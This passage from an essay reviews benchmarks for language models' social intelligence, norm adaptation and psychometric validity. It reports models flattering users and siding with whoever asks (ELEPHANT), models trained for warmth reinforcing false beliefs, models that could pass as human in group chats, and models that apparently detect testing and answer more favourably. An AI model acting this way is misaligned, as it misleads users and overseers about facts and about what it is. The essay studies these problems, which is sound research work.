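The panel's advice may also misrepresent those norms, because the guests are often celebrities or politicians who, Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge, may avoid controversial opinions on air. The dilemmas still have an advantage over invented items, because real people wanted to know the answers. Their main drawback is that they include few of the norms that Danes follow without thinking. A guest at a Danish dinner who found the stew too salty, for example, would probably just ask for more bread. Such cases rarely appear because people write in when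 they don't know what to do, and the programme prefers entertaining problems.

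## What is lost when a norm is scored as a preference?

Testers can avoid writing an answer key by showing raters two replies and asking which is better. This is quick and produces a score that developers can use to rank or train their models. But the score measures what raters like, whereas a norm belongs to a particular group, applies to particular roles, and can forbid a remark that most raters would enjoy.

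### Two groups in one average

Suppose Lena tells her friends that she didn't get the job she wanted, and gets two replies. One comforts her, and the other suggests what to do next. Of 100 raters, 60 belong to a group in which 90 per cent want comfort after bad news, and 40 to a group in which 90 per cent want practical advice.

| | Votes for comfort | Votes for advice | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
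| Larger group (60 raters) | 54 | 6 | 382 for comfort |
| Smaller group (40 raters) | 4 | 36 | 382 for advice |
| Everyone | 58 | 42 | 56 for comfort |

The last column uses the Elo formula in reverse to calculate a reply's lead from its votes. The lead is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of one reply's votes divided by the other's, so for all the raters together it is 400 × log₁₀(58/42), or about 56 points. Both groups have a strong preference, but in opposite directions, so the combined result looks like a slight preference for comfort. The lead would also be 56 points if all 100 raters belonged to one group whose members could hardly decide.

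Measuring how often raters agree doesn't distinguish these two cases, because two raters picked at random would agree 51 per cent of the time in both. In the two-group example, raters agree 82 per cent of the time within a group and 18 per cent across groups, but a researcher who doesn't know about the groups sees only the overall 51 per cent and will probably blame careless raters or a hard question. Similar differences between groups may explain some of the modest agreement in studies such as UPHELD.

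The winner also depends on whom the tester recruits. With 40 raters from the first group and 60 from the second, advice would win 58 to 42, even though each group's preferences were unchanged. A developer who trained a model on the original votes would teach it to comfort everyone, which would suit 58 of the 100 raters, while a model that could tell the groups apart would suit 90.

The simplest remedy is to publish the whole distribution of votes, with a separate result for each group. Testers don't have to guess in advance that nationality or age divides people. If each rater judges many scenes, testers can look for raters who tend to vote alike. The separate results are less precise, because 100 votes divided among ten groups leaves only ten each. If nine of those ten people want comfort, the true share in their group could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent. And six people in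 the larger group still wanted advice, so a chatbot that knows Lena's group can't be sure what she wants, though it could ask her.

### Norms that change from group to group

Separate results help the tester, but a model in a conversation has to work out which norm applies. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that behaving appropriately is mostly a matter of doing this. On their account, people act on a sense of what someone like them does in a situation like this one, which they learn largely from other people's approval and disapproval. What is appropriate for an AI also depends on its role, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent. Bicchieri defines a norm by what people expect of one another, while Leibo and colleagues put more weight on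 what a group rewards and punishes, which is easier for a tester to observe.

Cross-cultural tests usually treat a country as the group. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) has about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and the model has to judge whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable. The model is given either the country alone, the country and a general value that people there hold, or the norm itself. Even when given the norm, the best models were right less than 82 per cent of the time, while people were right more than 95 per cent of the time. Ignorance of foreign customs can't explain those errors, because the models had been told the relevant custom. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

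To apply a norm, a model also has to read the situation correctly. Norms about deference, for example, depend on who has power over whom. In *The Shape of Power*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had native speakers label scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films. On the French scenes, people's agreement with one another was .98 for a speaker's gender but only .57 for the difference in power between two speakers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people about power was .32 on the French scenes and .23 on the Arabic ones. If a model gives the wrong answer about how to address a boss, it may have learned the norm but misidentified the boss.

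Many norms also belong to groups much smaller than a country. Two groups of friends on the same street can differ over whether to answer bad news with sympathy or a joke, and newcomers have to learn this by watching. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested whether models can learn norms this way. Each model joined 1,000 simulated group chats in which three or four other members, played by a small Gemini model, followed an unstated norm. When the tested model broke the norm, the others reacted, sometimes with a direct complaint and sometimes with mockery.

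When somebody objected, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down within three turns in 84.3 per cent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7 per cent, and four older or smaller open models in 57.6 to 71.9 per cent. Models responded better to direct complaints (80.4 per cent) than to parody (61.4 per cent). However, an apology counted as backing down, so a model that apologised whenever anyone seemed annoyed would score well without identifying what it had done wrong.

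Jacniacki and Bilski therefore also examined whether models learned from examples. For Claude and Gemini, the more often the others had demonstrated the norm before the model's first mistake, the fewer mistakes it made afterwards (correlations of −.33 and −.24). The open models showed no such pattern. The researchers take this as evidence of adaptation, and it may be. But a model that goes longer without a mistake also sees more demonstrations before its first one, and it is more likely to go longer if the norm happens to suit it. An easy norm could produce both the late first mistake and the few later ones.

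The most useful part of SCENE may be its pairs of opposite norms. As with Priya at the dinner and at the cooking club, no fixed style can satisfy both norms in a pair. Models complied 99.3 per cent of the time in groups that used informal address, but 64.3 per cent in groups that used formal address. They also did better when the group expected written replies than when it expected only a reaction such as an emoji (97.1 against 82.6 per cent). A test with only informal groups that expected written replies would have made the models look almost perfect.

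### Can't adapt, or doesn't?

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, June 2026), a later benchmark from the same team, tries to separate a model's ability to follow a local norm from its default behaviour. It uses 38 group chats of 20 to 34 messages each. Two or three of the messages show other members following an unstated norm, and the last message in the chat calls for a response from the model. In some groups, for example, friends answer bad news with a practical suggestion or a question about what went wrong, and sympathy is out of place. In others, they commiserate and nobody is supposed to solve the problem.

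A language model wrote the chats, and the researchers selected them by hand. To check that the examples mattered, they had Gemini 3 Pro answer the last message of each candidate chat without having seen anyone follow the norm. They dropped the chat if the reply already complied, because a model could pass it through its default politeness.

Eight models then wrote three replies to each chat under four sets of instructions, for a total of 3,648 replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each reply followed the norm, and a model passed a chat if at least two of its three replies did. The table compares two of these sets. In one, the model was told only to write its next message. In the other, it was told that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm, but not what the norm was.

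| Model | Chats passed, no hint | Chats passed, with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 46.1% |

Most of the rise in the average comes from two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Without them, the average rises from 30.3 to 33.8 per cent, or slightly more than one extra chat out of 38. Two gentler instructions, one to reply only to the latest message and one to pay attention to the group's tone and habits, made no difference on average.

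Gemini and Claude Fable 5 evidently had the ability to avoid most of the failures they made without a hint. Nobody told them the norm, so they must have worked it out from the chat, and they could have done so without the hint. Something in their default behaviour stopped them, perhaps a habit of being sympathetic and thorough. The other six models' failures are harder to interpret, because these models may have missed the pattern, or noticed it but been unable to drop their usual manner. In another test, telling models outright to find similar earlier messages and imitate the responses could bring scores close to 100 per cent, so at least some models can write the right kind of message once they know what to copy.

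Whether the default is a fault depends on what the model is for. One of the norms requires sarcastic enthusiasm about other people's bad news, and a developer might be glad that a chatbot doesn't join in without encouragement. But a person joining the group would usually need no hint, and a model added to a group chat won't get one. The score without a hint is therefore the relevant one for predicting how a model will behave in a group chat, while the score with a hint is better for estimating what it could do, including for someone who wants to use it to infiltrate a group.

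These scores don't measure how often models fit into ordinary group chats. The screening kept only chats where a typical assistant's reply tends to fail, so low scores without a hint were likely. It also used a model from the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which improved most. If the screening removed chats that Gemini models handle well by default, it may have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's first score and exaggerated its gain. There is no human score for comparison. Each of the 38 chats is worth 2.6 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

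Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only judge in the main results, so it scored its own replies. The researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. They thought 38 of the replies followed the norm, but the judge had accepted only 26 of those, plus three that it should have rejected, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. Rescoring everything with Claude Opus 4.8 left the main pattern unchanged, which makes it unlikely that Gemini's big gain comes from bias towards its own replies. The researchers work for a company, Humalike, which may have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary chatbots lack this skill.

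### Liking a reply is not approving of it

Even within one group, raters can prefer a reply that breaks the group's own norms, as with flattery. Most people would say that a friend should tell you when you have behaved badly, but many would still give the higher score to the friend who says you did nothing wrong. The temptation is strongest when raters judge replies to their own messages, as on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces software for measuring models' personality traits, recalls the concern over an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 that gave wordy, emoji-filled replies on that site.

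In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of flattery, which they call social sycophancy and define as protecting a user's self-image more than the situation warrants. It includes agreeing with false statements, but also less obvious behaviour. In an example from Fast Feed's *This benchmark used Reddit's AITA*, a user asks how to deal with a difficult coworker, and the model accepts that the coworker is the difficult one. Across general requests for advice and posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the 11 models tested protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did, on average. The study also found that the human preference datasets that developers use to train models reward this behaviour.

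The human replies in that comparison come from a forum where people ask strangers for a verdict and bluntness is the norm, so a gentler reply isn't necessarily flattery. Another of the study's tests avoids this problem by giving the model both sides of the same conflict. Suppose Priya did tell Tom at dinner that his stew was too salty. In one conversation, she asks whether he was touchy to mind, and in another, he asks whether she was rude to say it. A model could reasonably side with either of them, or blame both a little. If it tells each of them that they did nothing wrong, it is siding with whoever is asking, rather than applying a norm. Models did this in 48 per cent of cases.

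Sycophancy seems more common in the conversations that matter most for social intelligence. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2026 analysis of people asking Claude for personal guidance in *31 posts tagged "ai-personality"*. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

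Training a model to be more likeable can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer replies and then tested them on tasks where mistakes have consequences. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title, the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief, and the effect was strongest when the user sounded sad. The warm models did almost as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those might not notice the change.

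Measuring warmth and flattery separately helps with this, since a single vote can't show which one a rater was rewarding. AA-PersonalityBench, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, scores them as different traits. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists 30 judged traits, combined into eight indexes, and 21 measured characteristics of how a model communicates. Someone choosing a model for a bereavement charity could look for high warmth and low flattery, which one overall rating wouldn't allow.

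But the benchmark measures how models communicate, not whether they are correct, and the two are hard to separate when judging flattery. Whether "Your plan is excellent" is encouragement or flattery depends on how good the plan is, and a judge who doesn't know that can only go by the tone. Separate scores therefore work best alongside tests like ELEPHANT's two-sided conflicts, where the tester can show that the praise didn't depend on the facts.

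### Rules that charm can't offset

Some norms rule out an action rather than call for more of a quality such as kindness. Suppose the mutual friend who told Alex that Jamie is applying for other jobs had asked him to keep it to himself. In the café, Alex says, "I hear you're looking around. Good for you, you deserve better." The remark is warm and encouraging, and a rater might well prefer it to a duller one. But it also betrays the friend, and its warmth doesn't make up for that.

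In a pairwise rating, a betrayal counts as one lost comparison among many. A model might beat its rival in 70 per cent of the scenes where it keeps people's secrets, but give a secret away in 5 per cent of all scenes and lose every one of those. Its overall win rate would be 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5 per cent, which would place it 119 Elo points above a rival that never gives away a secret. Without the betrayals it would lead by 147 points. The betrayals therefore reduce its lead by 28 points, and a slightly better sense of humour in the other scenes could make up the difference.

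Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule in a test of legal work, giving no credit for a document that meets every criterion but contains a serious fabrication. LoSoNA applies a similar rule to each message. Its judge is instructed to ignore how friendly or helpful a reply is, and if the group's norm bans reassurance, one reassuring phrase fails the whole message.

A benchmark can also report forbidden behaviour separately without letting it override every other score. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, sorted 809 measures into wanted and unwanted behaviour and applied them to ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed the wanted behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided the unwanted behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding unwanted behaviour,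 compared with 15.9 points on showing wanted behaviour. Averaging the two scores would have hidden much of the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one.

Supporting people's own learning was the weakest area on both measures. Models did what the researchers wanted in 45.9 per cent of those evaluations and avoided what the researchers didn't want in 16.3 per cent. Users may not mind, since many people who ask for help with an essay would prefer to have it written for them. Their votes would therefore be a poor way to discover the problem.

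Disqualifying a model for breaking a rule requires a more reliable judge than averaging its scores does. On ImpactBench, the majority of the human experts agreed with the model judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed, which is good enough for comparing models but not for disqualifying one. If a model broke a rule in 1 per cent of conversations, and a judge caught 90 per cent of the breaches but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other conversations, only about 15 per cent of the flagged conversations would contain a real breach, so people would have to check them before anyone acted on the result.

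Few social rules are absolute. If the secret is that Jamie is planning to hurt himself, Alex should tell someone. The tester has to write such exceptions into the rule, and people will sometimes dispute them. A long list of prohibitions also rewards a model that says as little as possible, because it never betrays a confidence, even though it gives Jamie little help. That is a reason to keep the score for good behaviour as well, but not to add it to the score for obeying prohibitions.

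### When neither reply is right

In a pairwise comparison, a rater given two rebukes has to choose one and can't answer that it would be better to say nothing. Saying nothing is often the best response when someone breaks a norm, and it was the most common answer in Rai and colleagues' study when that person was a stranger.

Suppose two of Lena's friends are arguing in the group chat over money one owes the other, and two models each write a message offering to mediate. All 100 raters think an outsider should keep out of it, but when they have to choose, 75 pick the shorter message. The model that wrote it leads by 191 Elo points, and the rating doesn't show that every rater would have preferred no message at all. A "both poor" label like *Social Arena*'s would only turn those votes into draws.

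Even when models write freely, neither may produce the right response. Most chatbots have had similar training, so if Lena's friends want practical advice, both models may offer sympathy. To find out what is missing, a tester can ask raters what the person should do before showing them any replies. If most raters describe something that appears in neither reply, the comparison is of little use.

A test can also include silence as an option. In SCENE, the model can send a message, react to an existing one or do nothing, because many mistakes in group chats are replies where a reaction would have been enough. In LoSoNA, the model has to write one message at a fixed point, which makes models easier to compare but means they can't get credit for staying out of a conversation. If responses are compared by vote, a tester could enter silence as a competitor and give it an Elo rating. If a model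 is rated below silence in arguments about money, it should stay out of them, even if it is rated far above the other models.

Staying silent works better in a group than in a private conversation. If Lena writes to a chatbot and gets no answer, she will assume it has crashed. In a private conversation, the equivalent of silence is usually a very short reply, such as "That's rotten. I'm here if you want to talk." Raters who compare replies side by side may think the shorter one is lazy, so they need to see it on its own, as Lena would.

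### Norms for people and norms for machines

An answer key can represent a group's norms accurately and still be wrong for a chatbot. One of LoSoNA's norms requires people to mention having made a similar mistake before they correct someone else's. "I did exactly the same thing last month" is a considerate way for a colleague to begin. LoSoNA gives each model a character to play, so a model that writes this is doing what the task requires. If the same model joined a real work chat under its own name, the answer that earned a mark in the test would be a lie. Winiarek and colleagues warn that models with this skill could pass as human, and say that this makes disclosure more important.

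Personality tests have a similar problem. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of human personality questionnaires to describe and compare language models, because the questionnaires don't measure an equivalent construct in a model. A model asked how often it starts conversations has no history of starting them to look back on. Similarly, a norm such as returning favours can help us understand people but may be little help in understanding a system that has no favours of its own to ask.

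Some norms depend on limits that people have and machines don't. We expect a friend not to repeat a secret, but we also rely on friends to forget most of what we say. A chatbot might store the whole conversation. If a friend listens to Jamie at 2 a.m., Jamie will feel that the friend is doing him a favor and that he shouldn't ask every night. No such feeling discourages him from talking to a chatbot every night, so the chatbot may need a norm that friends don't, such as occasionally suggesting that he talk to someone else.

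The right conduct depends on the speaker's role, but testers can find out which norms carry over from people to AI systems. They could show two sets of raters the same reply, tell one set that it came from a colleague and the other that it came from an AI system, and ask both how appropriate most people would think it. Krupka and Weber's method of paying raters to match one another's answers would suit this well. The human answer key is probably safe to use where the two sets agree, but the model needs its own where they differ.

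Raters may not have settled expectations about machines yet. People who have used chatbots for only a few years may disagree about whether a chatbot should comfort them, or may simply expect what current products already do. An answer key based on those expectations would reward models for resembling today's chatbots. Some items may have no norm yet, and a tester can report that instead of scoring the most popular answer as correct.

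## Do the scores measure a distinct ability, and do they predict conduct?

A social intelligence score is useful only if it measures something a general test doesn't and helps predict how a model will treat people. Psychologists struggled to show either for their own tests. Researchers who test language models face a further difficulty, because they compare a few dozen models from a handful of companies rather than hundreds of unrelated people.

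### Social scores and general ability

For *EQ-Bench*, Paech (2023) had models read a dialogue and predict how strongly a character would feel various emotions. Across 16 models, scores on the 60 questions correlated .97 with scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects. The two tests therefore shared about 94 per cent of their variation, and Paech thought they might be measuring similar aspects of broad intelligence.

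The high correlation with MMLU is weaker evidence against a distinct ability than it looks. The 16 models differed widely in general ability, and a weak model does worse than a strong one at nearly anything that involves reading. If their MMLU scores had been spread only a fifth as widely, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would have been about .62. The correlation also comes from the original version of EQ-Bench, which EQ-Bench now lists as "legacy". *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes the third version as a move from passive emotional understanding to active emotional intelligence in role-play, so its correlation with general knowledge may be quite different.

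Wang and colleagues claim nearly the opposite about *Social Arena*, that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, or almost uncorrelated with it. They point out that Qwen3.5-397B did about as well as Qwen3-Max on science, coding and agent benchmarks, and GLM-5 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5 lagged well behind those models on *Social Arena*.

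Two striking pairs of models in opposite orders on the two tests are compatible with a strong correlation between social and problem-solving scores, a weaker one, or none. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and we would expect roughly 15 of those pairs to be in opposite orders if the correlation were .90, about 27 if it were .70, and about 52 if there were no correlation.

In the *HEART* benchmark (2026), a model reads a conversation between someone in distress and a supporter, then writes the supporter's next message. Judges compare the messages in pairs, and the results become Elo ratings. Across 15 models, these ratings correlated strongly (.70) with scores on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, but some pairs of models didn't fit the pattern. GPT-o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both scored 65 on the index, but GPT-o3's *HEART* rating was 116 points higher. GPT-4.1 mini's rating was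 61 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although its index score was 18 points lower.

That correlation is imprecise. With 15 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about .29 to .89, and the result depends heavily on which models are included. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is .41 without the three Llama models, which include the two weakest, and .90 without the three Gemini models. The Gemini models may be worse at emotional support than their general ability would suggest, or they may just write in a style that the judges disliked. The benchmark's developers call supportive dialogue a distinct ability, "separable from general reasoning", but their data support only the weaker claim that general ability doesn't fully account for the ratings.

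To show that two abilities are independent, researchers would need a correlation near zero with a narrow confidence interval. Fifteen models are too few, because even a measured correlation of zero would have an interval from −.51 to .51. Narrowing the interval to between −.20 and .20 would take nearly 100 models, and more if many were closely related. Both tests would also have to be reliable, because scores that are mostly noise would show little correlation even if the abilities were related.

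An ability can be distinct without being independent, however. A more practical way to check for a distinct social ability is to remove the part of each social score that general ability predicts, then see whether the remainders still correlate with each other. *AGC-Bench* (2026) did this for creativity. A single factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variation in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. After the researchers removed whatever they could predict from a reasoning test that used letter-string analogies, one factor still explained 76.8 per cent among the 82 models with scores on that test. They concluded that creativity isn't just reasoning. But the remaining factor could still include general abilities that the test doesn't measure, such as knowledge or fluent writing.

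### One general factor, or a measure of size?

Researchers can use factor analysis to look for general ability across many tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how the method carries over from psychology, with models in place of people and tasks in place of test questions. The paper describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive, so a factor is a pattern in the scores and need not correspond to anything inside a model.

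Analyses of model scores usually find one very large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Scores on those tests generally correlated, with exceptions such as a correlation of only .04 between one coding test and a harder version of MMLU. None of the five tests measured social ability, so the study couldn't have found a social factor.

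A large general factor might be something like general intelligence, or it might just reflect how big the models are. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The ordinary factor model is

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of task scores, f is its few underlying abilities, L contains the "loadings" (how much each task depends on each ability), and e is error specific to each task. A computer estimates all of these from the scores alone. Kearns added a further assumption, that each ability depends partly on the model's size:

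f = w log n + u

In this equation, n is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), w is how strongly size affects each ability, and u is what size doesn't explain.

Kearns also changed the scale of the scores, because accuracy can't rise above 100 per cent and guessing stops it from falling far. If b is the accuracy on a task and c is the accuracy from guessing, the new score is essentially

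log[(b − c) / (1 − b)]

On a task with two options, c, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 0.5. Going from 60 to 90 per cent accuracy then raises the new score by 2.8, and going from 90 to 99 per cent raises it by 2.5. In raw accuracy, a large gain in ability near the top of the scale would look small.

With the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared, and language model size predicted about 47 per cent of the differences in that factor. With both changes, the largest three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, and that treating it as a general ability makes the scores harder to explain.

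The results don't fully support that conclusion. Kearns also ran the analysis with rescaled scores but no information about size, and the three main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the big factor, and including size seems to have made little difference. Removing the predicted effect of size from every task lowered the average correlation between tasks only from .64 to .48. Size evidently matters, but models also differ in training data and methods, and a developer who is good at both will probably raise scores on many tasks at once.

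In the full model, the sarcasm detection task fell mainly under the second factor, along with judgements about causes and, more weakly, logical deduction. This is some evidence that understanding sarcasm draws on the same abilities as other reasoning about language. But a factor has to account for several tasks, and the collection has too few social tasks to show whether they would form a separate factor.

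### Do social benchmarks agree with one another?

If several benchmarks measure social intelligence, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order, but benchmark developers often don't check whether they do. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 35.2 per cent of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure similar qualities, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4 per cent) gave some evidence of construct validity. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds and predates most of the recent social ones.

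We can make a few comparisons from published results. The table lists models from best to worst on each benchmark.

| One benchmark | Another benchmark |
|---|---|
| SI-Bench, direct replies (2025): Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4o | *HEART* (early 2026): Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Strimling and colleagues, predicting norms (2025): Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 | *HEART* (early 2026): GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
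| NICE (May 2026): Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | SCENE, backing down after an objection (2026): Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| NICE (May 2026): Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 | LoSoNA, no hint (June 2026): Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 |

The order changes in three of the four rows, but this overlap is far too small to judge whether the benchmarks agree. Two benchmarks would put a pair of models in the same order half the time by chance. Some of the gaps are also tiny. On *HEART*, Claude 4 Opus should beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 54 per cent of comparisons, and the two models in the last row differ by 0.002 on NICE and by a single chat on LoSoNA. The tasks are also very different. Helping someone flirt on a Chinese networking app may have little to do with comforting a grieving person in English. Benchmark developers could fix much of this cheaply by all testing the same twenty or thirty models.

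Paech's 2023 paper gives eight models' scores on both EQ-Bench and SECEU, an earlier test of emotional understanding. The two sets of scores have a correlation of only about .22. That is low for two tests of the same ability, but with eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.6 to .8.

The best evidence on agreement comes from one benchmark, *Social Arena*. Wang and colleagues split its scenes of each type into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The two halves gave similar rankings for conflicts, friendships, strangers, families and romance, so the rankings weren't just noise. But rankings from different types of scene agreed much less. The exceptions were business, workplace and neighbour scenes, whose rankings closely matched those from conflict scenes, probably because many of those scenes contained conflicts. So a model that is good at calming an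 argument isn't necessarily good at talking with friends, even when the method and the kind of rater stay the same.

This is consistent with the single rating that worked fairly well across Shoresh and colleagues' games, because models can differ in overall strength and also in what each does well. But an overall score depends on the mix of scenes, so the score for conflicts is more useful to someone choosing a model to mediate disputes.

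### Do human tests carry over to models?

The evidence that Schlegel and colleagues' emotional intelligence tests measure an ability comes from people, as it does for most tests of social ability. The best argument for treating a model's score on them as evidence of the same ability is that we can only infer the ability from answers in people too. It seems unfair to require stronger evidence for a machine. ChatGPT-4 could also write new test questions that worked about as well as the originals, which would be hard to do from memorised answers alone. Some human questionnaires have passed validity checks on models. For example, Serapio-García and colleagues found that a personality test was reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models.

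Critics reply that different processes can produce the same answer. They often put this in terms of measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in two groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), a position paper, argues that comparisons between people and models are valid only if the test has this property. According to the paper, if the test lacks it, either the test is flawed or the quality being tested works differently in models, if they have it at all.

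There is strong evidence that questionnaires often fail to measure in models what they measure in people. Many contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I stay calm under pressure" and "I panic easily", and someone who agrees with one will normally disagree with the other. According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People's average scores on the two kinds of statement correlated between −.69 and −.82, but models' scores correlated between +.61 and +.81, so a model that agreed with one statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Such habits of responding accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's.

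Models can also change their answers for reasons that have little to do with the question. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews studies in which translating an item shifted scores by 5 to 20 per cent. It also describes a study in which models rated their personalities more favourably as they answered more questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, apparently because they detected that they were being tested.

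These results are about self-descriptions, whereas a test of social ability has right and wrong answers, so a model that agrees with everything will fail it. Other objections apply to both kinds of measure. The test or something very like it may be in the training data, and a model's answer can change with the order of the options. Abilities may also be organised differently in models than in humans. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to group models' benchmark scores by the categories of a leading theory of human cognitive abilities and couldn't get an acceptable fit.

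A high score on a human test is good evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind, provided it hasn't seen them before. It is weaker evidence of the other abilities we would infer in a person with the same score. Someone who can explain why a colleague is offended has usually spent years among colleagues, and can probably also notice the offence and apologise for causing it. A model may have learned to explain offence from books, so researchers need to test those other abilities separately.

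### Predicting what a model does

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, carried out this kind of check on 17 models, though for attitudes rather than social ability. They gave the models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with behaviour in realistic tasks:

- For sexism, models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes.
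- For racism, models recommended neighbourhoods to people whose profiles differed only by race.
- For morality, models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to stand up to somebody in authority.

The questionnaires did fairly well on the usual checks. Small changes in wording made little difference, although reversing the order of the options did, and scores on different questionnaires were related much as theory predicts. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour, which shows that tests can agree with one another and still be misleading about conduct. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more biased way. Developers may have trained models to reject openly prejudiced statements without changing which words they use in a letter.

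A test made of realistic conversations is closer to the behaviour we care about, but it may still measure the wrong outcome. On *HEART*, human raters preferred the model's message to a person's in 46.8 per cent of comparisons and the person's in 35.8 per cent, with the rest tied. But the raters were onlookers, and the developers say the test measures how empathetic a message sounds, not how supported the recipient feels. They note that a slightly awkward reply that states a hard truth might do more good than a smoother one, and they want future work to follow people's well-being and relationships over time.

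ImpactBench, released in October 2026 by a team led from the MIT Media Lab, is a more ambitious attempt to score effects on people. Its measures come from 26 benchmarks and cover psychological, physical and social outcomes. Each measure is based on evidence that a behaviour helps or harms people. For example, studies suggest that students learn less when they rely on AI without guidance, so a model gains credit for helping a student reason towards a solution and loses credit for doing the work itself. A model judge then checks simulated conversations for the behaviour.

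The score measures how a model behaves with simulated users, not how it affects real users' learning, health or relationships. It relies on the inference that the model will probably affect real users in the same way that its behaviours affected people in earlier research. This is reasonable, but a simulated student may not get bored with hints and go elsewhere for the answer, as a real one might. Each model also had only six conversations per measure, so results for a single measure are rough.

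Experts agreed with the judge 83.3 per cent of the time, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of .667. This is evidence that the judge can recognise the behaviour in a transcript, but not that the behaviour changed anyone's life, which a transcript doesn't show. Rankings also shifted with the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so even a perfect judge wouldn't produce one definitive order.

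None of these three studies followed real users to see whether models with higher scores left them better off.

### A study that researchers could run now

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design would help answer most of these questions together. Suppose researchers choose 50 current models of various sizes, with no more than three from any family. They test two social abilities and one non-social ability, each by three methods, using new, unpublished scenarios.

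| | Multiple choice | Written reply, marked by people | Task with a checkable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring beliefs | Choose which colleague wrongly thinks the meeting has moved | Write to that colleague without giving away what the others know | Get everyone to the right room by messaging only those who need it |
| Following a group's norms | Choose the reply that fits a group chat | Write the next message in the chat | Join a group that uses formal address, with a program checking the forms used |
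| Non-social reasoning | Choose the timetable without a clash | Explain why a timetable has a clash | Write a timetable that a program can check |

Rating the written replies would be the main expense. With 50 models, three abilities, 40 replies per model for each ability, and three raters per reply, the study would need 50 × 3 × 40 × 3 = 18,000 judgements. At *Social Arena*'s cost of about $7.50 each, they would cost $135,000, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues spent. Different raters should score each ability, so that a rater who likes one model's style doesn't raise its scores on all three.

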